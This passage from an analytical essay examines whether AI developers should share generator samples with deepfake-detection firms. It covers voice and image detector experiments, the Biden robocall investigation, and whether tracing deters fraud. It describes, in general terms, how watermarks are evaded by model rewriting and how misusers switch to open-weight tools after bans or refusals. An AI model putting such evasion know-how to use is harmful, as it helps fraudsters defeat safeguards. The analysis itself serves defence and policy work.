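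This advice conflicts with the first position on a practical point. Knott and colleagues want a public tool to report a probability with a margin of error and to show which passages of a long text seem to be AI-made. Nemecek and colleagues need scores to measure how much editing a watermark can survive. Giving scores to accredited auditors and plain answers to everyone else could settle most of this conflict. Young and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for forensic investigators, who could see weaker evidence that would mislead the public.

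People often sum up the security case as "fewer copies mean fewer leaks", although none of the three companies puts it quite that way. Every partner that holds a copy of a secret is another place from which someone can steal it, and the developer can't take it back afterwards. This argument is convincing for watermark keys and for logs of what customers made. It is much weaker for ordinary output samples, because an attacker can get those from a public generator by paying for a subscription. A developer could therefore accept the security argument in full and still give samples to a detection firm.

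OpenAI has also worried about what people would do with a detector's answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reports that the company hadn't released a text watermark it had developed because it considered the watermark "trivial" to get around, for example by having another model rewrite the text, and feared unfair effects on people who aren't native speakers. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason. The sequel by Knott and colleagues cites a newspaper report that OpenAI had the tool for two years, that it was 99.9% effective on long enough texts, and that nearly 30% of surveyed ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it allowed reliable detection and a rival didn't. Knott and colleagues take this as evidence that the rules have to bind every company. OpenAI began watermarking text in the EU once the law applied to its competitors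 too.

OpenAI still supports cooperation. In *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), it says that methods for tracing content "should be built collectively" and names news organisations, device makers and online platforms as partners. It describes cooperation on common standards and checking tools. On this view, the industry should share a way to check content, while each company keeps the data that the checks rely on.

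The weak point is unmarked content, which a bank still needs a classifier to detect. Young and colleagues accept this and recommend better benchmarks that test detectors on real-world conditions and high-stakes cases. Someone has to supply the samples for these benchmarks, so although Microsoft's researchers support the second position on access to detectors and keys, their advice is compatible with sharing at least some output.

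### Partnerships should carry little weight

The third position combines several arguments from people who mostly don't object to sharing, but who expect little from it or fear what might come with it.

One argument is that classifiers can't keep up, and its two versions have different consequences for sharing. In the first, new generators appear faster than firms can retrain their classifiers. Samples and early access directly address this problem. In the second, synthetic and genuine content become so similar that classifiers have less and less to detect, and no quantity of samples will help.

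Knott and colleagues describe one way that any successful detection method could help developers improve the next generator. Suppose a detector identifies cloned voices by their overly regular pauses for breath. A generator's developer can measure the same regularity, add it to the errors that training is meant to reduce, and produce a model without the flaw. The developer needn't have bad intentions, since paying customers also want speech that sounds natural.

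Young and colleagues call this a "cat-and-mouse" race and add that the more often a detector is right, the more people trust it, and the more damage it does when it passes a fake as genuine. Bank staff who have seen their detector catch hundreds of cloned voices may stop checking calls in other ways once the detector clears them.

Attackers don't always keep their advantage. In Microsoft's experiments, one kind of attack fooled a detector in 41% of attempts, but only 2% after researchers trained the detector on examples of the attack. The claim that detectable differences will gradually disappear is also a prediction about the long run. The large errors that researchers now find on new generators could arise because those differences are disappearing or because detectors lag behind new generators. But some classifiers do well on generators they have never seen, which suggests that detectable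 differences remain, at least in images. For now, the lag seems to be the more pressing problem, and sharing can help reduce it.

Another argument is that people can avoid watermarks by using generators outside any agreement. Responding to news about OpenAI's unreleased watermark, Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, argued that because several companies offered very capable models, a determined cheat could choose one that didn't add a mark. Willison therefore called watermarking "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage". Willison saw the survey that Knott and colleagues used to argue for a general rule as part of the reason a single company would hold back. The competitive disadvantage is smaller now that EU law also covers OpenAI's rivals. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* similarly says that watermarks are likely to help mainly with content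 from popular models and to be of limited use when the stakes are high.

Willison's and Brookings's reasoning about watermarks also applies to partnerships. Suppose that 20 of every 100 cloned-voice frauds use a generator whose maker shares samples, and that the samples raise the share of that generator's fakes a detector catches from 75% to 95%. The detector then catches 19 of the 20 instead of 15, a gain of four frauds in every 100. If half of those fraudsters move to another tool, on which the detector still catches 75%, the gain falls to two. If the detector catches only half of the fakes from the new tool, the bank ends up slightly worse off than before. A partnership with one company can therefore work as intended and barely change the total number of frauds caught.

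Knott and colleagues have a partial answer. They point out that most open models are modified versions of a few well-known ones. If the makers of those few built in support for detection, and their licences required everyone else to keep it, detection would cover much of the open ecosystem. They accept that state-sponsored groups and other small, hidden users would ignore such terms. In a sequel, they propose a far more drastic step, prohibiting the open-weight release of the most capable models. That would seriously hurt researchers and honest businesses, and it wouldn't recall the models people have already downloaded.

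A detection firm can make its own samples with an open-weight model, so it doesn't need an agreement with that model's developer. Open-weight models limit how much fraud a partnership with a closed developer can prevent, but they don't make that developer's samples useless.

The civil-liberties argument is about power more than accuracy. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek made an influential version of it in 2020, using the phrase "content cartels" for arrangements in which large platforms jointly decide what to remove, with little outside scrutiny. Douek's main example was the platforms' shared database of terrorist content, so the argument needs some adapting to fit voice detection. If many banks buy detectors trained on the same few companies' samples, the detectors may all misjudge the same person. A customer whose real voice is flagged as synthetic at one bank could then have trouble at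 all of them, without knowing why or whom to ask for a correction.

Supporters of detection share some of these concerns. Knott and colleagues think developers should concentrate on reducing false positives, because a wrong accusation can damage someone's reputation and restrict free expression. They also want checks on whether a tool wrongly flags some groups more than others. But they see an advantage in company-run detection, because the company can look up the prompts behind an item and see how much of the work a person did. A civil-liberties critic might well worry about this, since it depends on the company keeping records of users' prompts.

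Someone who holds the third position can still support other protections for the bank. Young and colleagues want more effort put into certifying genuine content, and for voices they recommend combining audio checks with strong authentication, such as a second proof of identity. These measures work the same way whichever generator the fraudster uses. In the Fideuram case, calling the law firm back on a number the bank already had might have exposed the fraud without any voice analysis. But callbacks take time, and a bank can't make one for each of a million routine calls, so it might still want to use a detector to decide which calls need one.

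### Where the positions part

Some of the disagreements are about facts:

- Supporters of sharing expect a developer's samples to make classifiers clearly better, while sceptics think a detector could buy most of the same benefit or would lose it when the next model appears.
- Those who favour classifiers believe that synthetic content will keep leaving detectable traces, and others expect the traces to fade as generators improve.
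- The value of any agreement depends on how much fraud uses generators whose makers could sign it, and the three sides make different guesses about that.
- Developers that keep their data fear that wider access would help attackers more than defenders, whereas detection firms expect the opposite.
- ElevenLabs hopes that better detection will discourage fraudsters, but sceptics expect them to change tools.

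Others are about values:

- One side thinks a developer has done its duty when it can recognise its own output, and the other thinks it should also help outsiders to recognise it.
- Supporters of outside audits don't accept a developer as the only judge of its own safeguards, even when its claims are probably true.
- People who worry most about fraud will tolerate more false alarms than people who worry most about wrongly accusing a genuine caller or writer.
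- Some would let developers keep and search records of what customers made in order to catch criminals, and others would give up some detection to avoid having such records.
- Critics of industry pooling would accept weaker detection to keep a few companies from deciding together what counts as genuine.

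## Whether developer data makes detectors better

Most of the public record on sharing with detection firms comes from voice cloning, and most of the figures are the companies' own. Developers began by sharing data that any researcher could use. In 2019 Google contributed synthetic speech to ASVspoof, a public competition in detecting fake voices, and OpenAI published a large collection of text from its GPT-2 language model to help people build detectors. The voice deals of the last few years have been private agreements between a developer and a detection firm.

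### What the voice companies report

ElevenLabs gave Reality Defender 295 hours of speech. Reality Defender says this was about a fifth of its training data, so the full set would have held roughly 1,500 hours. In ElevenLabs' *Advancing AI Safety with Reality Defender*, Reality Defender calls the effect "transformative" and says it can now detect fakes in eight languages. Without before-and-after error rates, nobody outside the two companies can tell how much the audio helped.

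Reality Defender does say that it can produce training data at least ten times faster with ElevenLabs than with other voice platforms. But it credits this to an easy interface, which ordinary customers get too. Biometric Update reported that, according to a Consumer Reports investigation, cloning a voice on ElevenLabs required paying $5 and ticking a box to confirm that the speaker had agreed. A rival firm could presumably have bought much of the same audio, though not speech from the future models that the deal also covers.

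Independent researchers would find it hard to measure the improvement. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tests combinations of image detectors but leaves out Reality Defender and other commercial services, partly because they don't disclose their models or training data and nobody could audit the scores. Reality Defender has also made deals with two other makers of synthetic voices, PlayAI and Hume AI. The Hume deal gives it early access to new models, but Biometric Update's *Reality Defender partners with Hume AI for early access* gives no accuracy figures either.

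A 2025 agreement between NVIDIA and Pindrop produced better evidence. One of NVIDIA's Riva Magpie speech generators could copy a voice from five seconds of recorded speech without further training on that speaker, an ability called zero-shot cloning. NVIDIA gave Pindrop early access to the cloning model and withheld the feature from the public until safeguards were in place.

Shahbuddin (2025) reports in *Pindrop Collaborates with NVIDIA to Protect Against Unauthorized Voice Cloning* that Pindrop used the access to test and retrain its detector. The existing detector caught over 90% of a few thousand five-second clips. Pindrop's staff then generated another 8,000 clips, about 11 hours of audio, in male and female voices and several languages. They added call-centre noise and the kinds of compression that social media and video calls introduce, and retrained the detector on the result. The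 retrained detector caught 99.2%.

These are Pindrop's own figures, and the improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The detector classified fewer than 1% of the fakes as genuine speech both before and after retraining. If it caught only slightly more than 90% in the first test, most of the other results must have been inconclusive. Retraining therefore mainly turned inconclusive results into correct ones, which helps a bank because its staff have to deal with every uncertain call.

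Shahbuddin doesn't report how often the retrained detector flagged genuine speech. Suppose again that 1,000 of a bank's 1,000,000 calls are synthetic and that the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the genuine ones. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99.2% would catch 92 more fakes, but the share of flags that are correct would rise only from 15% to 17%. If retraining also increased the false positive rate to 0.6%, that share would fall to 14%.

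NVIDIA has since released voice cloning more widely. *magpie-tts-multilingual* (2026) describes a downloadable model, released in June 2026 for commercial use, that speaks twelve languages and can imitate a voice from a recording of three to ten seconds. Pindrop's published test covered a 2025 version in four languages, so the 99.2% may not apply to the newer one. Detection firms and fraudsters can now generate as many samples as they want with this model, so Pindrop's head start had ended by June 2026 at the latest.

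*Pindrop collaboration allows Nvidia to rein in zero-shot cloning feature*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, notes that the arrangement also helped NVIDIA bring its technology to market, and warns that some firms are "simply unleashing potent fraud engines, with little benefit". If early access makes a developer comfortable releasing a feature it would otherwise have withheld, detection may improve but there may also be more fakes to detect.

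### A test without the developer's help

In March 2024, OpenAI published 17 sample clips from Voice Engine, a voice-cloning model it had not released. Pindrop wanted to know whether its detector would catch the clones but had no access to the model, so it tested the detector on 10,000 clips it generated with an older, public OpenAI speech service, using six ready-made voices. Khoury (2024), in *Accurately Detect Deepfakes from OpenAI’s Voice Engine*, reports that the detector, which had never been trained on OpenAI's speech, classified 98.23% of the clips as synthetic and 0.14% as genuine, with the remaining 1.63% inconclusive.

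Pindrop's detector did better on OpenAI's older voices with no help than on NVIDIA's a year later before retraining. The two tests used different clips and probably different versions of the detector, so the comparison is rough. Khoury credits the 2024 result to earlier testing against more than 350 speech engines. Shahbuddin later explained that the detector does well on unfamiliar generators because it has been trained on similar designs. Pindrop also analysed OpenAI's clips and estimated a 75% likelihood that the system combined two types of component already common in open-source speech software. Samples from a developer add little when its new generator reuses familiar parts.

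Pindrop couldn't reach a firm conclusion about Voice Engine. Khoury says the detector performed similarly on the 17 published clips, but a detector that missed one clone in ten would still catch all 17 about one time in six. Khoury therefore asked OpenAI to release a representative set of samples. Pindrop could pay for the older voices, but only OpenAI could then supply more of the new ones.

### How much speech a detector needs

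In *Few-Shot Speech Deepfake Detection Adaptation with Gaussian Processes*, academic researchers Glazer, Chernin and colleagues (2025) measured more precisely what a few samples can do. They had four voice-cloning programs re-create recordings from LibriSpeech, a public collection of English audiobook readings. They trained several detectors on the real and cloned recordings, keeping about 15% of the speakers for testing. They also tested the detectors on clones from ElevenLabs, which they had left out of the training data. The equal error rates, which would be 50% for guessing, were between 0.1% and 0.4% for the four familiar programs and between 35% and 42% for ElevenLabs.

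The researchers then added a small number of ElevenLabs clips. The table compares their own method with ordinary retraining of a widely used detector.

| ElevenLabs clips added | Equal error rate, their method | Equal error rate, ordinary retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.31% | 42.48% |
| 5 | 7.89% | 16.17% |
| 10 | 4.86% | 15.55% |
| 20 | 3.31% | 12.56% |
| 50 | 1.14% | 11.73% |
| 100 | 0.54% | 10.97% |

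Their method classifies a new clip by its similarity to a store of labelled examples, so it can cover another generator just by adding examples to the store. It also makes extra examples by blending the numerical features of the new fakes with those of older fakes. Ordinary retraining on 100 ElevenLabs clips raised the detector's error rate on the four original programs from 0.2% to 2.3%, while with the researchers' method it stayed at 0.1%.

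This is good evidence that a detector improves when it gets samples from the generator it has to recognise. It is also evidence that the developer needn't be involved, since a hundred clips is a small purchase. Glazer and colleagues say paid access makes commercial speech hard to collect at scale, but a method that needs only 100 clips largely avoids that problem. Results on real calls would probably be worse, because both the added clips and the test clips came from clean audiobook recordings. The researchers also chose ElevenLabs because their detectors did worst on it, which left the most room for improvement.

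*Rapidly Adapting to New Voice Spoofing* (Garg, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found more modest gains under a wider range of conditions. The researchers trained detectors on the 2019 ASVspoof data, then gave them ten real and ten fake clips from a new setting, such as another language or a new set of generators. The equal error rate fell by up to 32% in relative terms for Japanese speech and 20% for a newer ASVspoof collection. One standard detector started at 22.15% on Japanese, so a 32% cut would still leave it at about 15%. Garg and colleagues expect that detection firms can often get such clips themselves. A bank may identify a fake call from other evidence, such as information about the caller's line, and a firm can generate fake speech itself as soon as a new method is available.

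The number of generators seems to matter more than the number of clips from each. Huang, Mao and Qian (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, trained detectors on fakes from 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 generators, with up to 40,000 clips from each, and tested them on ten other collections of speech. They repeated each setting three times with different random choices of generators. The best overall results came from all 16 generators with only 2,500 clips from each, a total of 40,000 fakes, which is the same size as the largest training set from a single generator.

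Huang and colleagues also varied the sources of genuine speech they used to make the fakes. Using more generators mainly improved accuracy at a fixed threshold and affected the equal error rate less consistently. Using more sources of genuine speech consistently lowered the equal error rate, meaning the detector separated real from fake more cleanly. A bank can adjust its own threshold, so it may gain more from varied genuine recordings, and a voice-cloning company is not an obvious source of those.

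The same researchers then built a large detector without any developer's cooperation, as far as their description shows. They combined 17 public datasets, added fakes they generated with seven recent programs, and adjusted the mix so that the biggest datasets didn't dominate. The detector caught an average of 96% of clips from nine commercial speech services, tested on 5,000 clips from each. It caught 98.9% of OpenAI's clips, close to Pindrop's figure for OpenAI's older voices, but only 86.3% of ElevenLabs' and 87.3% of those from Alibaba's Qwen3.

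The 96% somewhat overstates the detector's performance. One of the 17 datasets, *SpeechFake* (2025), includes speech from Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba's older service and iFlytek, so the detector may have trained on voices from four of the nine services. Without those four, the average is about 93%. The test also contained no genuine speech, so it didn't measure how often the detector raises false alarms. Still, it suggests that a well-built detector can catch most commercial fakes without special access, and that the benefit of a partnership depends heavily on the partner. Samples from ElevenLabs would have helped this detector much more than samples from OpenAI.

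Even the ElevenLabs result may not be due to missing data. A smaller version of the detector, trained on the same data, caught 92.1% of ElevenLabs' clips, more than the large one did, but only 55.9% of Qwen3's. A detector's size and design can evidently affect its results as much as a batch of new samples can. Hong and colleagues also warn that attackers can chain several speech systems together and produce traces that no single system leaves, and they don't think adding datasets one by one will solve that problem.

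### What the image experiments show

OpenAI's 2024 image classifier is an early example of a detector built by a developer with unlimited samples of its own output. It caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images in the company's own tests. OpenAI said that compression, cropping and changes in colour saturation made little difference, though some other changes mattered more. The classifier also flagged 5% to 10% of images from other companies' models, which were errors because its job was to recognise DALL·E 3 in particular. The test therefore shows that a developer can recognise its own model's images, but it does not show that the developer's samples would help an outside detector recognise images from other developers' models.

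In Microsoft's 2026 study, Young and colleagues guess that good proprietary detectors are about 95% accurate on known generators. They also cite research that found precision below 70% for off-the-shelf image detectors on difficult tests. The 25-point gap doesn't show how much knowing the generator helps, because accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, while precision is the share of flags that are right. On a test with 100 real and 100 fake images, a tool that flags 20 of the fakes and five of the real ones has a precision of 80% but an accuracy of only 57.5%. The proprietary and off-the-shelf tools also differed in design and faced different tests.

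Experiments that control the training data provide clearer evidence. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) trained a range of detectors on 144,000 images from two older generators, ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. Traditional designs were nearly perfect on ProGAN but often below 55% accuracy on generators outside the training set. The best design, SAFE, reached 93.9% after training on the same images.

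*Fusion Under Component Failure* describes a likely reason for the failures. A detector can learn to look only for the traces left by the fakes in its training data and call everything else real, including fakes with different traces. This also happens between current commercial products, so one developer's samples can't replace another's. *SciFigDetect* (2026) tested detectors on scientific figures made with OpenAI's GPT and Google's Nano Banana image models. Detectors trained on one model's figures did much worse on the other's, and one method recognised 95% of the GPT figures but under 12% of Google's.

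Detectors work better when they are trained on images from many generators. Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, downloaded thousands of image models from a public website and trained detectors on images from between 3 and 3,333 of them, always using 100,000 fake and real images so that only the variety changed. Detection improved steadily up to about 1,000 models and then levelled off, and it improved even on types of generator missing from the training data. In a related test, detectors trained on 1,000 randomly chosen models beat those trained on ten popular ones at every number of images, and using more than about 27,000 images brought little further improvement.

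Many of the downloaded models were modified versions of Stable Diffusion, so Park and Owens also tried 19 models chosen for their different designs. Detectors trained on these 19 did about as well on commercial generators as detectors trained on the thousands of downloaded models, even though they were trained on fewer than half as many images. Combining the two sets worked best. The final detector reached 89% accuracy on 21 generators outside its training data, 11 of them commercial. The researchers needed no partnership for this, but they consider the error rates still too high for many critical uses.

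Training a detector on more generators of one type can also make it worse at spotting images from other types. In *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026), a standard detector trained on two, three and then four GANs, an older type of generator, got better at spotting GAN images but much worse at spotting images from diffusion models, the type behind most recent image generators. Park and Owens found the opposite when they added diffusion models and tested on GANs. They used far more generators, which may explain the difference, but a detection firm with only a few partners is closer to the smaller experiment. If those partners all use similar technology, their samples could make the firm's detector worse at recognising fakes made with other technology.

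Adding more training data can also make a detector worse. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) started with 2.3 million training images for detecting manipulated faces and added about 14 million more. Performance on faces fell by 4.9% in relative terms. The paper concludes that the balance and quality of the data matter more than the amount.

Some detectors can be trained without AI-made fakes. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) describes a detector trained on 25,000 real images and an equal number of simple imitations, made by software that blended altered copies of real faces back into the photographs. It outperformed detectors trained on a standard collection of real deepfakes, with an average AUC of 91.3%. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random real image, so 50% is no better than guessing.) The method relies on the seams that face-swapping leaves, so it is unlikely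 to help as much with images generated from scratch or with cloned voices.

In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence against the value of any one developer's samples. They made images with 42 recent generators and based each prompt on a real photograph, so that detectors couldn't rely on differences in subject matter. Some generators appeared in both the training and test sets, and others only in the test sets. The detectors didn't consistently do better on images from the generators they had trained on. In one comparison, the average AUC was 86.4% for familiar generators and 87.0% for new ones. In another, it was 86.5% for familiar generators and 85.3% for new ones. Once a detector has trained on a wide enough range of generators, it may gain little from training on any particular one.

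Training on the collection as a whole still made a large difference. On the hardest set, which included proprietary generators and images that had been compressed, blurred or otherwise processed, the best ready-made detector had an AUC of 55%, against 75.2% for the best one trained on REALIS. The benefit varied widely with the detector's design. On clean images, training raised one detector from 39.5% to 98.4% but another only from 49.9% to 64.1%. Gushchin and colleagues also found that processing hurt detectors mainly by making them flag real images as fake. More samples from a developer would not directly reduce those false positives.

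Detectors do worse on newer generators, but a good one loses only a little on average, and the large failures are on particular models. FOX, the image detector that was only 76.3% accurate on GPT-Image-2, had an average AUC of 96.1% across all 33 generators in its tests. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* reports an average of 93.4% for the 14 released after December 2024, compared with 88.8% for the best rival.

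### What a partnership adds to bought samples

A detection firm rarely needs a partnership to get enough samples. If 100 clips can adapt a voice detector, or 8,000 short ones in Pindrop's case, the firm should be able to generate them with an ordinary customer account. A single partnership also adds limited variety, because the developer can supply samples only from its own generators. The developer can offer unusual voices, languages and settings, and perhaps the internal access that Cao and colleagues use to find images a detector gets wrong. These extras are most useful when the detector performs badly on a generator, which the firm can check by buying a few samples first.

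A less obvious benefit of developers sharing outputs is permission to use them. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, paid for access to four commercial video generators, including Kling 3.0 and Google's Veo 3.1, and made clips of people speaking to an audience or camera. They report that the terms of the platform they used don't allow anyone to train on the commercial clips, so they could use them only to test detectors. Because of the platform's restrictions, they also left out official statements, such as a politician speaking at a podium, which are among the videos a newsroom would most want to check.

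The results suggest that detectors could benefit from the training material. All nine detectors in the study were trained on an older collection of face-swap videos. Of the two examined in more detail, the better one had an AUC of 70.5% on videos from open models but 48.3% on those from commercial models, slightly worse than guessing. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the open-model videos also included some made from still images and some of official statements. A detector firm that respects the commercial models' terms can't fix its weakness on their videos simply by paying for access. A contract with the developer could give it the right to train on the output and lift restrictions that block realistic examples of abuse.

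Early access to a new generator's outputs improves detection only for as long as a firm would otherwise need to get samples and update its detector. Suppose fraudsters make 100 calls a month with a newly released voice generator. A detector catches 80% of them before it is trained on samples from the generator and 95% afterwards, and a firm without early access needs three months to buy samples, retrain and install the update. A firm with early access would catch 15 more fakes a month for those three months, or 45 in total. After that, both firms would catch the same number.

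The delay may also get shorter. Hong and colleagues estimate that retraining takes months or years, but Glazer and colleagues' method can add a generator without retraining. A firm using it could buy samples on launch day and adapt its detector soon afterwards, though testing the update and installing it at a bank would still take time. Early access would then mainly help with generators that differ a lot from earlier ones, since a detector can already catch most fakes from the others.

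Samples from an unreleased model can also show whether a detector needs an update. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) tested a detector on images from new generators and retrained it whenever its accuracy fell below 90%, which added 13 generators to its training. A detection firm can follow such a rule only if it has labelled examples from each new generator. A few hundred samples before launch would be enough for a useful check, and would spare the firm from retraining a detector that already works. That is far less data than the 295 hours that Reality Defender received.

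None of these experiments isolates the value of early access. *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) comes close. It orders 36 image generators by release date, trains detectors on the older ones and tests them on the newer ones. A developer and a detection firm could run a similar test by training two copies of the same detector, only one of them with pre-release samples, and comparing them on launch day and again a few months later. They would also have to test both on genuine calls or photographs to measure false alarms, which the published results from the voice partnerships leave out.

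## Whether traceability deters misuse

ElevenLabs gave Reality Defender speech for training, hoping that detectors would catch more fakes and that fewer people would try to make them. Catching a fake means recognising that a recording is synthetic, which may be enough for a bank to stop a payment even if nobody ever traces the recording. Tracing it means finding out which generator made it, which customer account ordered it and who was behind the account, and investigators can do this long after the money has gone. Deterrence requires more than either, because people have to expect that someone will trace and punish them, and decide that the attempt isn't worth it.

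### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in the primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November. The caller ID showed the number of a former state party chair, who was running a campaign for Biden and had nothing to do with the calls.

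Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script. NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024) reports that Kramer paid Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, $150 to make the recording. Carpenter used ElevenLabs and says the job took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Kramer then hired the telemarketing company Voice Broadcasting to play the recording to a list of likely Democratic voters. The company made 9,581 calls in about an hour, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US communications regulator.

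The state attorney general's office gave Bloomberg a copy of the recording the next day. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that ElevenLabs' own public classifier gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. Other tools recognised the recording as fake but couldn't identify the generator.

Pindrop identified a likely source for the voice in the Biden robocall. Its chief executive, Balasubramaniyan (2024), explains in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* that the company removed silence and noise, reduced the audio to phone quality and scored it in 155 quarter-second segments. It then compared traces in the voice with those of 122 speech generators, and put the likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs, or a system with similar components, at 99%. When Murphy and colleagues ran Pindrop's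 cleaned copy through the ElevenLabs classifier, the estimated likelihood that ElevenLabs had generated the audio rose from 2% to 84%.

The developer's classifier was therefore of little use on a raw phone recording until an outside firm cleaned it. Pindrop had collected its own samples from the speech generators, so it apparently didn't need a sharing agreement to make the match.

ElevenLabs heard about Pindrop's findings, traced the clip to a user and suspended the account, according to an anonymous source quoted by Murphy and colleagues. The suspension came on 26 January, five days after the calls went out. The account was Carpenter's, and he says he didn't know how Kramer would use the recording. The ban may not have hindered him much, since he used ElevenLabs again a few weeks later, presumably through a different account, to show NBC News how he had made the fake.

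Investigators found Kramer by tracing the calls. The Industry Traceback Group, a telecoms body that traces calls back carrier by carrier, identified Lingo Telecom as the first carrier for many of them. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, which said that Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, had placed the calls for Kramer. On 6 February, the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office named Life Corporation as the source in *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) and said it could not yet confirm media reports that ElevenLabs' software had made the voice.

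The FCC cites Life Corporation's 7 February reply to a subpoena as its evidence that Kramer was the client. Investigators therefore seem to have had his name about two weeks before Carpenter told his story to NBC on 23 February. Kramer publicly took responsibility three days later. The FCC cites Pindrop's analysis as evidence of which software made the voice, but the phone records led investigators to the man who ordered the calls.

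ElevenLabs' records might also have led investigators to Carpenter, and through him to Kramer, because customers had to pay by credit card to clone a voice. Murphy and colleagues couldn't establish whether the company gave those details to the authorities. Such records would matter more if a fake voice message were sent through an encrypted app, because investigators couldn't trace it from carrier to carrier as they can a phone call. But giving investigators access to the records raises privacy problems.

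### What happened to Kramer

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The offence was displaying a false caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm, which would have been just as illegal with a human impersonator. Lingo settled with the FCC for $1 million.

New Hampshire also charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all 22 in June 2025 (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer admitted arranging the calls, so stronger evidence of who made them would not have helped the prosecution. His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law didn't cover the primary, which they called a meaningless straw poll because the national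 party hadn't approved it. They also said he hadn't impersonated a candidate, because the message didn't include Biden's name and Biden hadn't declared himself a candidate in the primary.

In November 2025 a federal judge in a civil case ordered Kramer to pay three voters $7,500 each and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. He had never responded to the lawsuit. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he refused to pay either the voters or the FCC.

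Officials wanted the case to be a warning. NHPR (2024), the local public radio station, quoted the state's attorney general as saying "Don't try it." When the FCC announced its fine, its chair said "we will find you, and you will pay", according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Levies $6 Million Fine Against Biden Robocaller* (2024). The authorities found Kramer, but at the end of 2025 he was still refusing to pay. Still, he had gone through a trial that could have sent him to prison for decades, and that alone might discourage some imitators.

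It's hard to say whether better tracing would have discouraged Kramer himself. Carpenter said in a court declaration that Kramer had told him nobody could trace the call because its caller ID was fake. If Kramer believed that, a clearer idea of how investigators work might have stopped him. But Kramer says he made the calls to alert the country to the dangers of AI, and Fortune (2024) reports that he planned to stay quiet only until after the South Carolina primary, in which case he had little reason to fear being traced.

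### When a scammer would switch tools

Later in 2024 Pindrop traced another political fake, an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, to TorToise, a free open-source speech generator. Biometric Update's *Pindrop introduces voice deepfake detection tool, tracks down Harris spoof source* reports that Pindrop couldn't tell whether the fake's maker had run TorToise privately or used a commercial product built on it. If the maker ran it privately, no company had an account to suspend or a payment record to give the police.

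Suppose a scam using a commercial voice service earns 500, and a scammer whom investigators trace pays a penalty of 10,000. The expected penalty is the chance of being traced multiplied by 10,000. The same scam earns only 400 with an open-weight tool that nobody can trace, because the voice is less convincing.

| Tool | Chance of being traced | Earnings | Expected penalty | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
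| Commercial service | 2% | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Commercial service, better tracing | 8% | 500 | 800 | −300 |
| Open-weight tool | 0% | 400 | 0 | 400 |

Better tracing turns the scammer's gain of 300 from using the commercial service into a loss of 300. The scammer would give up if that service were the only option, but because the open-weight tool is available, the scammer switches to it and continues the scam.

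The table also implies that a well-informed scammer would have switched already, because 400 is more than 300 even before tracing improves. The commercial service is the better choice only while the chance of being traced is below 1%. Scammers who still use it at 2% must be underestimating the risk, unaware of the alternative, or finding it harder to use than the table assumes. Better tracing is most likely to deter the ones who can't easily switch.

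Sharing could still reduce harm in several ways:

- **The substitute is worse.** If what scammers earn is what victims lose, each scam that moves to the open-weight tool costs victims 400 instead of 500.
- **It costs more.** Suppose the tool takes 1,000 to set up. Someone planning two scams would lose 200 overall and give up, but a gang planning 100 would pay only 10 per scam and carry on.
- **It needs skill.** If 100 scammers each run one scam on the commercial service and only 60 of them can operate the open-weight tool, victims' losses fall from 50,000 to 24,000.

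These barriers are falling as companies release downloadable voice-cloning models such as NVIDIA's Magpie. Detection can still reduce the earnings from an untraceable tool, even without its developer's cooperation. If banks' detectors stopped half of the calls made with it, the expected gain would fall from 400 to 200, and victims would lose half as much.

The penalty matters as much as the chance of being traced. If only a quarter of traced scammers are penalized, an 8% chance of being traced means a 2% chance of being penalized, and the commercial service yields 300 again. For a scammer in a country that won't prosecute, the only penalty may be a closed account. If replacing the account costs 100, an 8% chance of losing it reduces the expected gain from each scam by only 8.

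### What misusers do after a ban or refusal

The best public evidence on switching tools comes from OpenAI's threat reports, which describe people it has banned from ChatGPT. The reports mostly cover written scams, hacking and propaganda rather than cloned voices, and OpenAI sees little of what people do elsewhere.

Some misusers turn up at another company. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), an actor that OpenAI disrupted in 2024 was behind an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025. Another group used ChatGPT to write phishing messages and asked it about automating more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Neither case proves that a ban caused the move, since many of these groups use several models at once.

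OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a clearer case. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports also described a much larger effort that ran Chinese open-weight models on its own computers. The refusal may have delayed the campaign slightly, but it doesn't seem to have stopped it.

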